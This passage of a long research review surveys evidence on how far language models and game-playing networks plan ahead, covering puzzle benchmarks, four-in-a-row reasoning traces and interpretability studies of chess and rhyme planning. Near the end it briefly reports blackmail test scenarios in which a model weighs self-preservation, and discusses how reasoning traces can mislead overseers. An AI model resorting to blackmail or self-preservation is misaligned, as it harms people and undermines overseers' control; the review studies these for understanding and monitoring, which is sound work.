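More recent models do far better. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025, updated 2026), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp created 360 new problems in eight domains from an international planning competition. The set includes Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps, while those in PlanBench have at most 5 blocks and need at most 16 steps. To disguise the problems, they replaced every name with a random string. A separate program checked each plan, and valid plans of any length counted.

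| Solver | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with disguised names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Scorpion Maidu (planning program) | 234 | 234 | none |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |

The planning program Scorpion Maidu won one of the competition's tracks in 2023, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's result is impressive. The comparison is unequal, because Scorpion Maidu had half an hour on an ordinary processor and the language models used vastly more computation. The result still shows that language models can produce valid plans for large problems. GPT-5 solved 152 of the disguised problems, while GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, solved none. Corrêa and colleagues think training for reasoning probably explains the improvement,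 though the two models differ in other ways.

A model might still recognize a disguised domain. Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning traces show that it regularly identified four of the eight domains from their structure alone, including Blocksworld and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. It never identified the other four. If its performance depended mainly on recognition, the disguise should have lowered its score much more in those four. But the number of problems it solved fell by seven in each group, from 141 to 134 in the domains it failed to identify and from 104 to 97 in the ones it recognized.

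This is better evidence of general problem-solving than the chess experiment provides, and it counts against the idea that reasoning only helps a model use what it has memorized about a particular problem. The language models still depend on names to some extent, since they all did worse without them. Gemini 3.1 Pro also used far more reasoning tokens on the disguised problems and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536, which may explain part of its small drop in performance.

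The traces also show that a model can produce a valid plan without much search. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from the bottom up. This makes the plan longer than necessary, but it works for any number of blocks and never requires the model to compare alternatives.

### The dispute over the Tower of Hanoi

In June 2025, Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which seemed to show a firm limit on reasoning models. The study used four puzzles that could be made gradually larger. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one.

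To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the other n − 1 on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves, then

M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, which gives M(n) = 2^n − 1.

Five disks therefore take 31 moves, eight take 255, ten take 1,023 and twenty take more than a million.

Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models with versions of the same models without extended reasoning. On small puzzles, the versions without reasoning did as well or better. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles, but on large ones every model's accuracy fell to zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. Near that point, the reasoning models started to write shorter reasoning traces, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had failed to develop general problem-solving abilities.

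Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the experiments had measured things other than reasoning, such as limits on answer length. Each move takes about ten tokens to write, so the full solution for a tower of more than about 12 disks doesn't fit within a limit of 64,000 tokens. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making its answer too long. When Lawsen asked for a short program that solves 15 disks instead of a list of 32,767 moves, several models had very high accuracy, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

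Lawsen also found an error in River Crossing, another of the four puzzles. Pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution. Shojaee and colleagues had included such cases and counted them as failures.

The error was real, and the revised version omits the impossible crossings, along with towers of more than 12 disks. But the output limit doesn't explain why accuracy collapsed at eight disks, where the complete list of moves takes only about 2,550 tokens, or why the mistakes came so early. The first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks, and within about the first 100 of 1,023 with ten. Lawsen suggests that models misjudge how much they can write and stop too soon. That could explain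 an unfinished list, but not an illegal move near the beginning.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the output explanation directly by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, starting each new request from the position it had reached. The model still struggled at around eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns and shared a record of the moves, they struggled even with four disks. They rarely broke the rules, but often moved disks back and forth without finishing.

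A different result from Shojaee and colleagues matters more for lookahead. They put a complete solution method into the prompt, so that the model only had to follow it, but accuracy still collapsed at about the same number of disks as without it. The same happened in another puzzle, Checker Jumping. If the models had failed because they couldn't find the right moves, the method should have helped. The failures seem instead to come from carrying out the steps and keeping track of the disks.

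### Carrying out a plan that someone else supplies

A small rate of error is enough to ruin a long solution. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and never corrects a mistake. It then completes L steps with probability p^L, and the length at which it succeeds half the time is

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p).

H is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, 693 at 99.9%, and 6,931 at 99.99%. A gain of less than one percentage point can thus make the longest manageable task ten times longer, even if the model has become no better at planning.

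Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured this kind of reliability in a task that requires no planning. They gave each model a dictionary that assigns a number to every word, followed by a list of words, and asked for the sum of the numbers. The list supplies the plan, so the model only has to look up each word's number and add. They searched for the longest list that each model could handle in a single response with at least 80% accuracy.

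Without written reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 couldn't get past six steps. With it, DeepSeek-R1 managed more than 100, Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. The task involves no choices, so none of these gains can come from lookahead. A reasoning model that solves longer problems than its predecessor may simply be making fewer mistakes.

A model's error rate can rise after earlier mistakes, although the formula assumes it is constant. When Sinha and colleagues planted false answers in the conversation history, models without extended reasoning became less accurate on later steps. Qwen's reasoning models were unaffected, perhaps because they worked out each new step without using their earlier answers.

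The Tower of Hanoi results don't fit a constant error rate either. One error every 40 moves would cause more than half of all five-disk attempts to fail, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time. Each move is apparently harder when there are more disks, perhaps because the model has more to track.

Software around a language model can supply the reliability the model lacks. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that divided the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle into small steps and completed more than a million moves without a mistake. Language models on their own tend to fail after five or six disks, according to the same study. The system did not need to look further ahead to solve the taller tower, because the same method works at any height.

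Some researchers have still drawn conclusions about planning from tests of length. In *SokoBench*, Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026) gave models a version of Sokoban set in a straight corridor, with the player at one end, the goal at the other and a single box in between. Accuracy fell sharply once the solution needed more than about 25 moves. They describe this drop as a possible "fundamental constraint on forward planning capacity".

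But the player only has to move in one direction. The scoring accepts only an answer that repeats the same letter the right number of times, so this is a test of counting, as Monti and colleagues recognize when they explain the failures. Access to a planning program helped only modestly, because the model often described a corridor of the wrong length to it. In that version of the test, vertical corridors were also much harder than horizontal ones, although the planning problem is the same.

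### Why a long solution need not involve deep search

The length of a solution is the number of actions it contains. The depth of search it requires is how far ahead a solver has to look, at the hardest choices, to tell a good action from a bad one. Suppose a solution has L choices, each with b plausible options, and a wrong option reveals itself only after d further steps. A solver that checks everything then examines roughly

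L × b^d

positions. Length multiplies the work, while depth raises it exponentially.

For someone who knows the method, every move in the Tower of Hanoi is determined, so b is 1 and the ten-disk puzzle takes 1,023 easy steps. A single chess move can take more work. If three moves are plausible at every ply and a mistake shows only after eight plies, the player has 3^8, or 6,561, lines to consider. Depth also depends on what the solver already knows. Someone who has never seen the Tower of Hanoi has two or three legal moves at each turn and may well have to search.

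*Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) accordingly treats the length of the solution and the number of available actions as separate causes of difficulty. The four puzzles that Shojaee and colleagues used differ in both respects:

| Puzzle of size N | Length of the shortest solution | What makes a choice hard |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 2^N − 1 | Nothing, once the solver knows the method |
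| Checker Jumping | (N + 1)² − 1 | Few options, but pieces can't move back |
| Blocks World | Proportional to N | About N² options; finding the shortest plan is very hard |
| River Crossing | Depends on N and the size of the boat | Many crossings break the rules |

Across these puzzles, the number of moves required didn't predict whether the models would fail. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but not a River Crossing problem with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web contains few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles. Lawsen attributes such differences to how hard each decision is. Both explanations could be right, since a solver that hasn't memorized a method has to search.

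Dellibarda Varela and colleagues separated length from difficulty more clearly by changing the size of the boat. With four seats, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved River Crossing for 100 pairs, which takes nearly 200 crossings. The solver can repeat a simple routine in which two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back, so everyone stays with their own agent. With three seats and only four or five pairs, the solutions are far shorter, but the model used the most tokens and failed most often. Few sequences of crossings are legal there, and the solver can't just repeat one pattern.

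Results on the planning problems of Corrêa and colleagues fit this pattern, with one exception. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best relative to the planning program Scorpion Maidu in domains whose plans repeat the same few actions. In one of these, it solved all 45 problems and the program solved 30. In full Sokoban, where one careless push can make a puzzle unsolvable, it solved 15 and the program solved 22. The exception is Miconic, in which a lift carries passengers between floors. Gemini solved 36 of those problems and the program solved all 45, although a solver can deliver the passengers one at a time with no risk of a dead end. GPT-5's longest valid plan, at 1,729 steps, was also for a Miconic problem.

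## Whether models act on the search they write out

A language model can write pages of analysis about a game without using it to choose a move. Scores don't show whether the model used its analysis, because a good move earns the same result either way. Chen and colleagues therefore compared what models wrote with what they played in four-in-a-row, a game van Opheusden and colleagues had used to study people. Much less has been written about this game than about chess, so models are less likely to rely on remembered positions.

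### Turning traces into search trees

Each pair of the 27 models in the tournament played four games, taking turns to go first. For each move, a model received the rules and the board as text, wrote its reasoning and then named a square. The analysis covers the 14 models whose full reasoning was available, including DeepSeek-R1, several of Alibaba's Qwen3 models and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. These 14 models produced 9,696 traces.

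GPT-5 converted each trace into a search tree. For example, if a model wrote that it could play on square X and that its opponent might answer at Y or Z, the tree would have X at depth 1, with Y and Z below it at depth 2. GPT-5 was instructed to include only moves that the text names explicitly.

To check the trees, Chen and colleagues compared 140 of them with trees that a person had transcribed. They used the similarity measure from *ReJump* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which extracted trees from solutions to mathematics problems. They counted the moves that must be added or removed to turn one tree into the other, divided by the size of the larger tree and subtracted the result from 1. The average similarity was 0.956. The two versions agreed on the length of the longest line in 98.6% of traces, and GPT-5 did not systematically miss deeper moves.

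One of GPT-5's instructions may have made the trees too large. If a model listed the squares its opponent would need to complete a line, GPT-5 recorded each square as a possible reply. Some replies in the trees may therefore only describe a threat, without any lookahead.

### How far and how widely the models searched

The longest line in a trace averaged 1.78 plies, so on average it did not get past the opponent's first reply. Averages for individual models ranged from 1.00 to 3.48. A depth of 1 means that a model named its own candidate moves but no replies.

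Models that wrote larger search trees won more often. GPT-OSS-120B also won more often at its high reasoning setting than at medium, which Chen and colleagues take as causal evidence that more search improves play. This comparison holds the model constant, but a higher setting lets the model do more of everything, including rereading the board, so the gain need not come from search.

When Chen and colleagues used search depth and breadth together to predict win rates, only breadth (the number of first moves a model considered) was a significant predictor. But 14 models are too few to rule out a benefit from depth, especially since the models that searched more widely also tended to search deeper. In mathematics and the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24, Zeng and colleagues similarly found that reasoning models did better by trying more varied solutions. The models'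 individual attempts weren't necessarily more accurate.

Chen and colleagues contrast this with people, whose skill they attribute mainly to deeper search. But people in van Opheusden and colleagues' learning experiment gained at least as much from overlooking fewer patterns as from planning deeper. A model that considers more first moves is also less likely to overlook a good one, so the contrast is weaker than it sounds.

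The depth figures are not comparable either, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human estimate of 4 to 6 plies comes from a program fitted to people's moves, while the language models' 1.78 comes from counting the moves named in their written reasoning. A language model may also look ahead without writing anything down. Researchers could get comparable figures by fitting the same program to language models' moves, or by asking people to think aloud while they play four-in-a-row.

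### Fitting a rule to the moves

The main question is whether the deeper parts of a tree affect the choice of move. Chen and colleagues tested several rules for turning a tree into a move, all using the same kind of heuristic evaluation as the human model. The myopic rule scores the position right after each candidate move. The full-tree rule scores the end of each line and carries the values back by minimax. A third rule, the discount model, mixes the two. For a position in which the opponent is about to reply, its value is

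V = (1 − γ)h + γ min V′

where h is the heuristic value of the position, min V′ is the lowest value among the positions after the opponent's replies, and γ is a weight between 0 and 1. When it is the model's own turn, the highest value takes the place of the lowest. Setting γ to 0 gives the myopic rule, and setting it to 1 gives the full-tree rule.

In the opening section's example, this formula gives move A a value of 3 − 8γ and move B a value of 1, so B has the higher value when γ exceeds 0.25.

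The fitted rules allow for inconsistent play by making the probability of each move proportional to e^V. A player with γ = 0 would choose move A 88% of the time. At γ = 0.25 the two moves would be equally likely, and at γ = 1 the player would choose A about once in 400 moves. Chen and colleagues could therefore estimate γ for each language model by finding the value that made its actual moves most probable, while also fitting the weights in the evaluation.

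One model had too few usable trees, which left 13 models. The myopic rule predicted each model's moves better than the full-tree rule did. On turns where only one rule picked the model's move, the myopic rule was right 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. The fitted γ was near zero for every model.

The trees still helped to predict moves. The myopic rule, which considers only the candidate moves that a model wrote down, was more accurate than a rule that scores every legal move. The advantage was greatest for models that listed few candidates. Those models' choices apparently depend in large part on which moves they list.

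### Reasons to doubt a γ of zero

Chen and colleagues repeated the fit with a more general set of board features. The myopic rule again fit every model better than the full-tree rule, and γ was zero for 10 of the 13 models and 0.21, 0.23 and 0.44 for the other three. The researchers describe these values as small, but a player with a γ of 0.44 would choose correctly in the example above. GPT-OSS-120B at its medium setting had the 0.44, so at least for this model, the estimate depends on the choice of board features.

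They also generated artificial moves from each rule and checked whether the fitting procedure could identify the rule that produced them, which it did for 12 of the 13 models. This makes a fault in the procedure unlikely, but doesn't show that the pattern count used to evaluate positions matches the models' own judgements. A model may write that a line wins when the pattern count at the end of the line favors its opponent. Carrying the count back would then predict the wrong move even if the model had acted on its analysis.

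Uneven trees could cause a similar problem. If a model analyses a reply to one candidate move and none to another, the full-tree rule compares a position after the opponent's reply with a position before it. The reply usually makes the position look worse for the model, so the rule may penalize the moves the model examined most closely, which are probably the ones it favored. The evaluation accounts for whose turn it is, which should correct some of this bias but perhaps not all.

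Like Collins and colleagues' Intuitive Gamer, a myopic rule can block the opponent's threats without calculating the opponent's next move, if its evaluation gives those threats enough weight. The models that gave them more weight won more often. In four-in-a-row, calculating the opponent's first reply may add little to such an evaluation. A low γ would then be less of a handicap than in chess, where simple evaluations miss far more.

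### Deleting parts of the trace

Chen and colleagues also edited the reasoning traces of three models, because a rule can predict a model's moves without describing how the model chose them. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each paragraph as describing the board, analysing a candidate move or announcing the decision, and recorded the depth of every imagined move. The researchers then deleted some paragraphs, gave the rest back to the model that had written them as its own reasoning, and made it answer at once.

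They always deleted the paragraphs that announced the decision, since the model could otherwise have copied its answer. Deleting only those changed the move in at most 2.1% of turns. The table shows how often the move changed, for each of the three models, when the researchers also deleted analysis of the chosen move or of the most heavily analysed alternative:

| Analysis deleted | Chosen move | Largest alternative |
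|---|---|---|
| All of it | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| All except paragraphs naming only the model's own first moves | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% | 2.1%, 0.0%, 1.7% |
| As above, but also keeping paragraphs naming only the opponent's replies | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% | 1.7%, 0.0%, 1.7% |

The written analysis clearly influenced the answer, since the models often chose a different move when all the analysis of their original choice was deleted. Restoring the shallow paragraphs almost eliminated this effect. Neither partial version restored the paragraphs that follow a line through several moves, because these usually name moves at more than one depth, yet the models nearly always returned to their original choice. Chen and colleagues conclude that the shallow evaluation of each candidate drives the decision.

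But the shallow paragraphs may already state what the deeper analysis found. Suppose a model proposes a square, works out in the next paragraph that the opponent can't stop two threats at once, and then writes that the square wins. The last paragraph names only the model's own first move, so the researchers would restore it, and the model could repeat its conclusion without the analysis behind it. The experiment shows that the model rarely needs the deep text when it gives its answer, but it doesn't show whether that text helped the model reach its conclusion.

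Researchers could test whether a model acts on its written search by deleting the conclusions and keeping the deep lines. They could also change the outcome of a deep line from a win to a loss and let the model continue reasoning. If the model still chose the same move, that would be much stronger evidence that its lookahead doesn't affect its choice.

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) recommends another method, resampling. Researchers cut a trace at a chosen sentence, have the model write the rest many times, and compare the outcomes. In scenarios where a model may resort to blackmail, sentences that the researchers wrote or copied from elsewhere had little effect on its decision, while sentences with a similar meaning that the model generated in context had a much larger effect. Models also tended to bring back ideas that the researchers had removed. For four-in-a-row,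 researchers could cut each trace just before its first deep line and compare the model's choices in continuations with and without such a line.

The results also come from a single game and from models released no later than 2025. The tournament included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but their full reasoning was not available, so nobody knows whether they made more use of their lookahead. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication or a reply.

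### Why a model might ignore its own analysis

Chen and colleagues offer three possible explanations, which could all be partly true. One is that language models are bad at the bookkeeping a search tree requires. A model has to keep track of which position each line started from and carry values back through a long text. *Internal Tree Search Execution in Transformers* constructs transformers, the type of network language models use, that can control a tree search themselves. The transformer architecture therefore allows this bookkeeping, at least in simple settings, but ordinary training may not produce it.

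Kang, Teh and Lee (2026), in *LinTree*, studied this bookkeeping in a small model. They trained it to write out a search for each puzzle and then give the solution. In one version, each step recorded only an action and the resulting position. In another, it also gave the number of the earlier position from which the step started. After reinforcement learning, the results were:

| Puzzle | Solved without numbering | Solved with numbering | Failures without numbering where the search had found a solution |
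|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks World | 97.3% | 100% | 74% |
| Grid navigation | 94.9% | 100% | 94% |
| Sokoban | 85.9% | 89.6% | 71% |

Most failures in the version without numbering therefore occurred because the model did not use a search that had already succeeded. Numbering the positions reduced that share in Sokoban from 71% to 45%, which supports the bookkeeping explanation. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) suggests that training on search traces can help for a different reason, because a model may benefit from a consistent pattern in the text regardless of its meaning. Numbering also makes the text more regular, so it might help in both ways.

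The same results show that even a small model can act on a long written search if it is trained to. But these puzzles have no opponent, and the model can tell when it has reached the goal. The Game of 24 is similar. A player given 3, 11, 11 and 12 can stop after finding (3 − 11/11) × 12, because one solution is enough. In four-in-a-row, the player has to compare uncertain positions and assume that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the player. Training on problems with checkable answers might teach a model to look for a line that works without teaching it minimax. If so, gains in mathematics would carry over more readily to puzzles than to games, though none of these experiments tested that.

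A second possibility is that models have learned to choose moves in another way, such as by reacting to the most obvious threat. This fits the link between winning and how heavily a model weighs its opponent's threats. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* also reports that models' internal states show a short planning horizon during reasoning, and that models mostly work from one step to the next.

Ignoring deep lines may also be sensible if they are unreliable, since errors accumulate along a line of play as in any long solution. The lines that models write in chess often contain mistakes. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) gave language models 1,000 positions from human games and asked each for a move and the best continuation. They counted a move as a mistake if it reduced the expected win rate by 10% or more. GPT-5.6 Sol's first move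 avoided mistakes in 86.8% of positions, but its whole line was free of mistakes in only 61.5%. The figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro were 89.0% and 63.0%.

This could justify giving less weight to distant positions. It is a weaker reason to ignore the opponent's first reply, as a γ of zero implies, because an immediate threat in four-in-a-row is not hard to predict. A model with a good evaluation might gain little from calculating that reply, but one that misses such threats would benefit from using its own analysis.

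Prompting models to look ahead can make their choices worse. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) tested language models in a matching procedure in which participants do best by stating their true preferences, whatever happens later. A prompt to think one step ahead raised the average error from 4.2% to 7.8%, while a two-step prompt raised it only to 5.1%. Most of the increase came from GPT-4o and Gemma, and Claude and Gemini were largely unaffected. Lookahead can't improve on honesty in this procedure, so the result shows that unnecessary analysis can mislead a model, but it is little evidence about games in which lookahead is useful.

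None of these explanations accounts for why models write deep lines at all. Chen and colleagues suggest that models face too little pressure to leave out analysis they don't use. People find calculating slow and tiring, so they have a reason to stop when it no longer affects the decision, but a model rewarded only for its answer has no such reason.

Learning to produce long lines of moves could also improve a model's immediate choice of move. Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*, trained image and video generators to choose chess moves. With the same training budget, learning to predict several moves improved the choice of the first one, even though the program never played the rest. The video model generates all the moves together, so the later ones may still have influenced the first.

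Chen and colleagues propose training that explicitly rewards the use of deep lookahead. Bhaskar and colleagues tried something similar in chess. Their model, QUEEN, connects a small language model to a chess network. In each round of training, QUEEN analyses the positions after three candidate moves, and another language model combines these analyses into an explanation of which move is best and why. QUEEN then learns to write that explanation directly. This is a verbal form of value backup. Over seven rounds, QUEEN's rating rose from 1782 to 2697.

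The rise in QUEEN's rating can't be credited to its own lookahead alone, because the chess engine Stockfish filtered the training examples and supplied a good move when all three candidates were mistakes. It is also unclear whether the finished model chooses its moves because of the lines it writes or has learned to recognize good moves and explain them.

### What an overseer can learn from a trace

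Developers and safety researchers read reasoning traces partly to find out what a model intends to do. Chen and colleagues warn that this can mislead them, because a model may write out a careful search that does not determine its choice. A reader could then overestimate how far ahead the model plans and miss the simpler rule behind its behaviour. There is still some reason to read the traces, because in the deletion experiment the analysis of the chosen move often affected the answer.

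In *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, Parfenova (2026) found a similar mixture in explanations of chess moves. Parfenova removed move names from GPT-4.1-mini's explanations and asked other models to identify the move it had chosen. Llama 3.3 succeeded 4.7% of the time from the board alone, 7.3% with the edited explanation, and 68.0% when the explanation still named the move. Llama often failed to give a usable answer, so it may have missed information that a better reader would find.

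In another test, Parfenova gave Qwen2.5-32B a short explanation taken from an unrelated puzzle. The model then ranked the correct move among its top three in 26% of puzzles, down from 42%. An explanation can therefore influence a choice even when it has nothing to do with the position. These results apply only indirectly to the reasoning traces that overseers read, because GPT-4.1-mini is not a reasoning model and explaining a move differs from reasoning towards one.

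In the blackmail scenarios, Macar and colleagues found that statements about self-preservation had almost no effect on whether the model went ahead, while sentences that formed a plan had a larger effect. An overseer who looked only for alarming motives could have focused on the wrong part of the trace. To find out which sentences matter, an overseer needs the full trace and the ability to rerun the model from the middle of it. Outsiders usually have neither for closed models.

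## Lookahead inside networks that write nothing down

A language model that doesn't use the lines it writes out might still look ahead in the calculations behind each token. In these calculations, called a forward pass, the input goes through a fixed series of layers, each of which updates a set of numbers called activations. If activations can represent later moves and their consequences, strong play without written analysis need not come from pattern recognition alone. The best evidence of this kind of lookahead so far comes from networks that play only one game.

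### A chess network without search

Ruoss and colleagues wanted to know how much of a chess engine's search a network could learn in training. They used the engine Stockfish to estimate the player's chance of winning after every legal move in every position from 10 million Lichess games. At 50 milliseconds per move, this took about 24 years of computing time and produced 15.3 billion estimates. They then trained a network with 16 layers and 270 million parameters (adjustable numbers) to predict those estimates. During a game, the network rates each legal move and the program plays the one with the highest rating, without generating the opponent's possible replies.

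The network solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, where a correct solution required the whole sequence of moves. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in its training data, so it can't have relied on stored answers. The similar network that Mészáros and colleagues built also did well on puzzles with unfamiliar sets of pieces.

Some of the network's failures have little to do with lookahead. Its input is only the current board, so it can't detect when a position is about to occur for the third time, which makes the game a draw. When several moves look certain to win, it may switch between plans and never finish the game. Ruoss and colleagues worked around this by using Stockfish to choose among the top moves in such positions. But a chess master who reviewed the network's games also found occasional tactical mistakes, which better lookahead might have prevented.

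Explicit search still improves play substantially. In a tournament between programs, the network finished about 400 points below the version of Stockfish used to train it. Leela Chess Zero, an engine that combines a neural network with search, was rated 2292 when its move-choosing network played alone and 2858 with 400 search simulations per move. To find out whether such networks also search internally, researchers have to examine the networks' activations.

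### How a later move affects Leela's choice

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the activations of Leela's move-choosing network with the search switched off. The network's 15 layers keep separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could look for signs of a future move in the activations for the square where it would end.

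They needed positions in which a quick judgement was unlikely to be enough. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles that have a single winning move and a best line of at least three plies. They discarded the puzzles that a smaller, weaker version of Leela could solve and those that Leela itself got wrong, which left about 22,500. Selecting puzzles this way is good for finding lookahead if it exists, but it can't show how often Leela uses it in ordinary positions.

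In one of the puzzles, White moves a knight to the square g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If Leela looks ahead, the activations on h4 should affect whether it chooses the knight move, even though the rook doesn't move there until the third ply.

To test this, Jenner and colleagues changed each position slightly, for example by adding or removing a piece. They picked changes that had a large effect on Leela's preferred move but little effect on the weaker network's. They then ran Leela on the original position, but replaced the activations for one square in one layer with those from the changed position. If Leela became less likely to choose the right move, the original activations must have held information needed to choose it.

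In the middle layers, the destination square of the third ply mattered far more than most other squares. Replacing its activations in layer 10 had an average effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the right move from 50% to 13%. Apart from that square, the altered square and the destination of the first ply, the most influential square in each puzzle had an effect equivalent to a drop from 50% to about 37%.

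In later layers, the first ply's destination mattered most, so information seems to pass to it from the third ply's destination. Much of this transfer goes through one attention head, a component that copies information between squares. The head has 4,096 weights, one for each pairing of squares. In over a tenth of the puzzles, zeroing the one weight linking these two destinations had an effect at least as large as a drop from 50% to 18%. Zeroing all the other weights at once had a much smaller effect.

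Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe, a small program used to read specific information from a network's activations. It identified the destination of the third ply with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a network with random weights. A probe can pick up information that a network never uses, so the replacement experiments are stronger evidence. Together, the probe and the replacement experiments show that Leela represents a later move and that this representation affects its first move.

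This could still be elaborate pattern recognition. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% before the selection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the player sacrifices a piece there. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. Leela may have learned common combinations as units, including the square where they end, without working out each move in turn.

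### How far ahead Leela looks

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests to the fifth and seventh plies. The fifth ply strongly affected Leela's choice of move in some kinds of puzzle and had almost no effect in others. A probe could sometimes identify the destination square of the seventh ply, but with low accuracy, and Cruz considers this depth close to Leela's limit.

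Cruz also looked for signs that Leela compares lines, which Jenner and colleagues had not tested. In 609 puzzles, Leela gave two first moves roughly equal probability. Disrupting the activations for the third ply of one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other. A player comparing two lines would react the same way if one stopped working.

The evidence for minimax is weaker because it depends on the opponent's replies. When a reply landed on a separate square, disrupting that square had no significant direct effect, although probes could read some information about replies. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in these puzzles may simply be obvious. To show that Leela performs something like minimax, researchers would need to test positions with several plausible replies and find that Leela judges its own move by the most damaging one. Cruz acknowledges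 that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

Even when Leela finds the right line, it may not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would have chosen if it had stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer had the right move but the final output was a different one. The tests of Jenner and colleagues showed similar but somewhat smaller effects in these puzzles, so the lookahead seemed to be working. About 87% of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and Leela usually played a quiet move instead.

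Sandmann and colleagues think the last layers favour safe play, which is sensible in most games but wrong in these puzzles. When they changed the activations so that Leela gave less weight to its opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. But with the same change, Leela also solved about a third of the puzzles in a general set that no layer had solved before. The change may therefore help partly by making Leela play more aggressively, which puzzles tend to reward. Still, the result inside the network resembles Chen and colleagues' finding that models often worked out deeper lines in written traces without relying on them.

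### Plans in Sokoban networks

Researchers have also looked for plans inside networks that play Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) studied a network that passes its activations from one step to the next, which lets it continue an earlier calculation. Probes could predict which way the network would push the boxes. Changing the activations to alter a probe's prediction also changed the boxes' later movements, so the network forms a plan and uses it to choose its moves.

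It also revises its plans. In one level, it first planned to push a box down and to the right, but later did something else. But the researchers found no sign that it holds two plans at once or compares their values, and they describe the evidence for search as very limited.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) reports that giving the network extra time, by showing it the starting position ten times before it had to move, raised its solve rate by 4.7%. It also describes an earlier probing study that suggested the network searches from both the current position and the goal. If so, the network could build a route piece by piece without comparing complete routes.

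### Language models that plan a rhyme

In 2025, Anthropic researchers found a form of planning in a general language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. As Maar, Paperno and colleagues recount in *What's the plan?* (2026), the model was given the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and wrote a second ending in "starving rabbit". Its activations already represented "rabbit" at the end of the first line, before it began the second. When the researchers suppressed this representation, the model ended the line with "habit" much more often and changed the words leading up to it.

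Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set out two conditions for this kind of planning. A representation of a later word must cause the model to write that word, and must also cause it to choose earlier words that lead up to it. Being able to predict a later word from the activations isn't enough. For example, a probe might predict what comes after 0, 2, 4, 6 even if the model only ever counts in twos.

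The first test required models to plan one word ahead. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose "an" because the next word will be "accountant". Of five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, only the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. The smallest two always chose "a". Suppressing the representation of the planned word made the models worse at choosing "an", so the result meets both conditions.

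Writing a couplet requires planning over a whole line. Hanna and Ameisen changed the activations for the rhyme at the end of the first line, and the largest model then used the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the new words in the middle of the line didn't make the new rhyme any easier to reach, so the models had chosen a rhyme in advance without often planning the words that lead up to it.

Maar and colleagues found more planning when they tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, changing the activations at the end of the first line in a similar way. To see whether the second line led towards its rhyme, they removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to fill in the missing word. Every model restored the intended rhyme more often than chance. Models steered towards a new rhyme restored that rhyme at about the usual rate.

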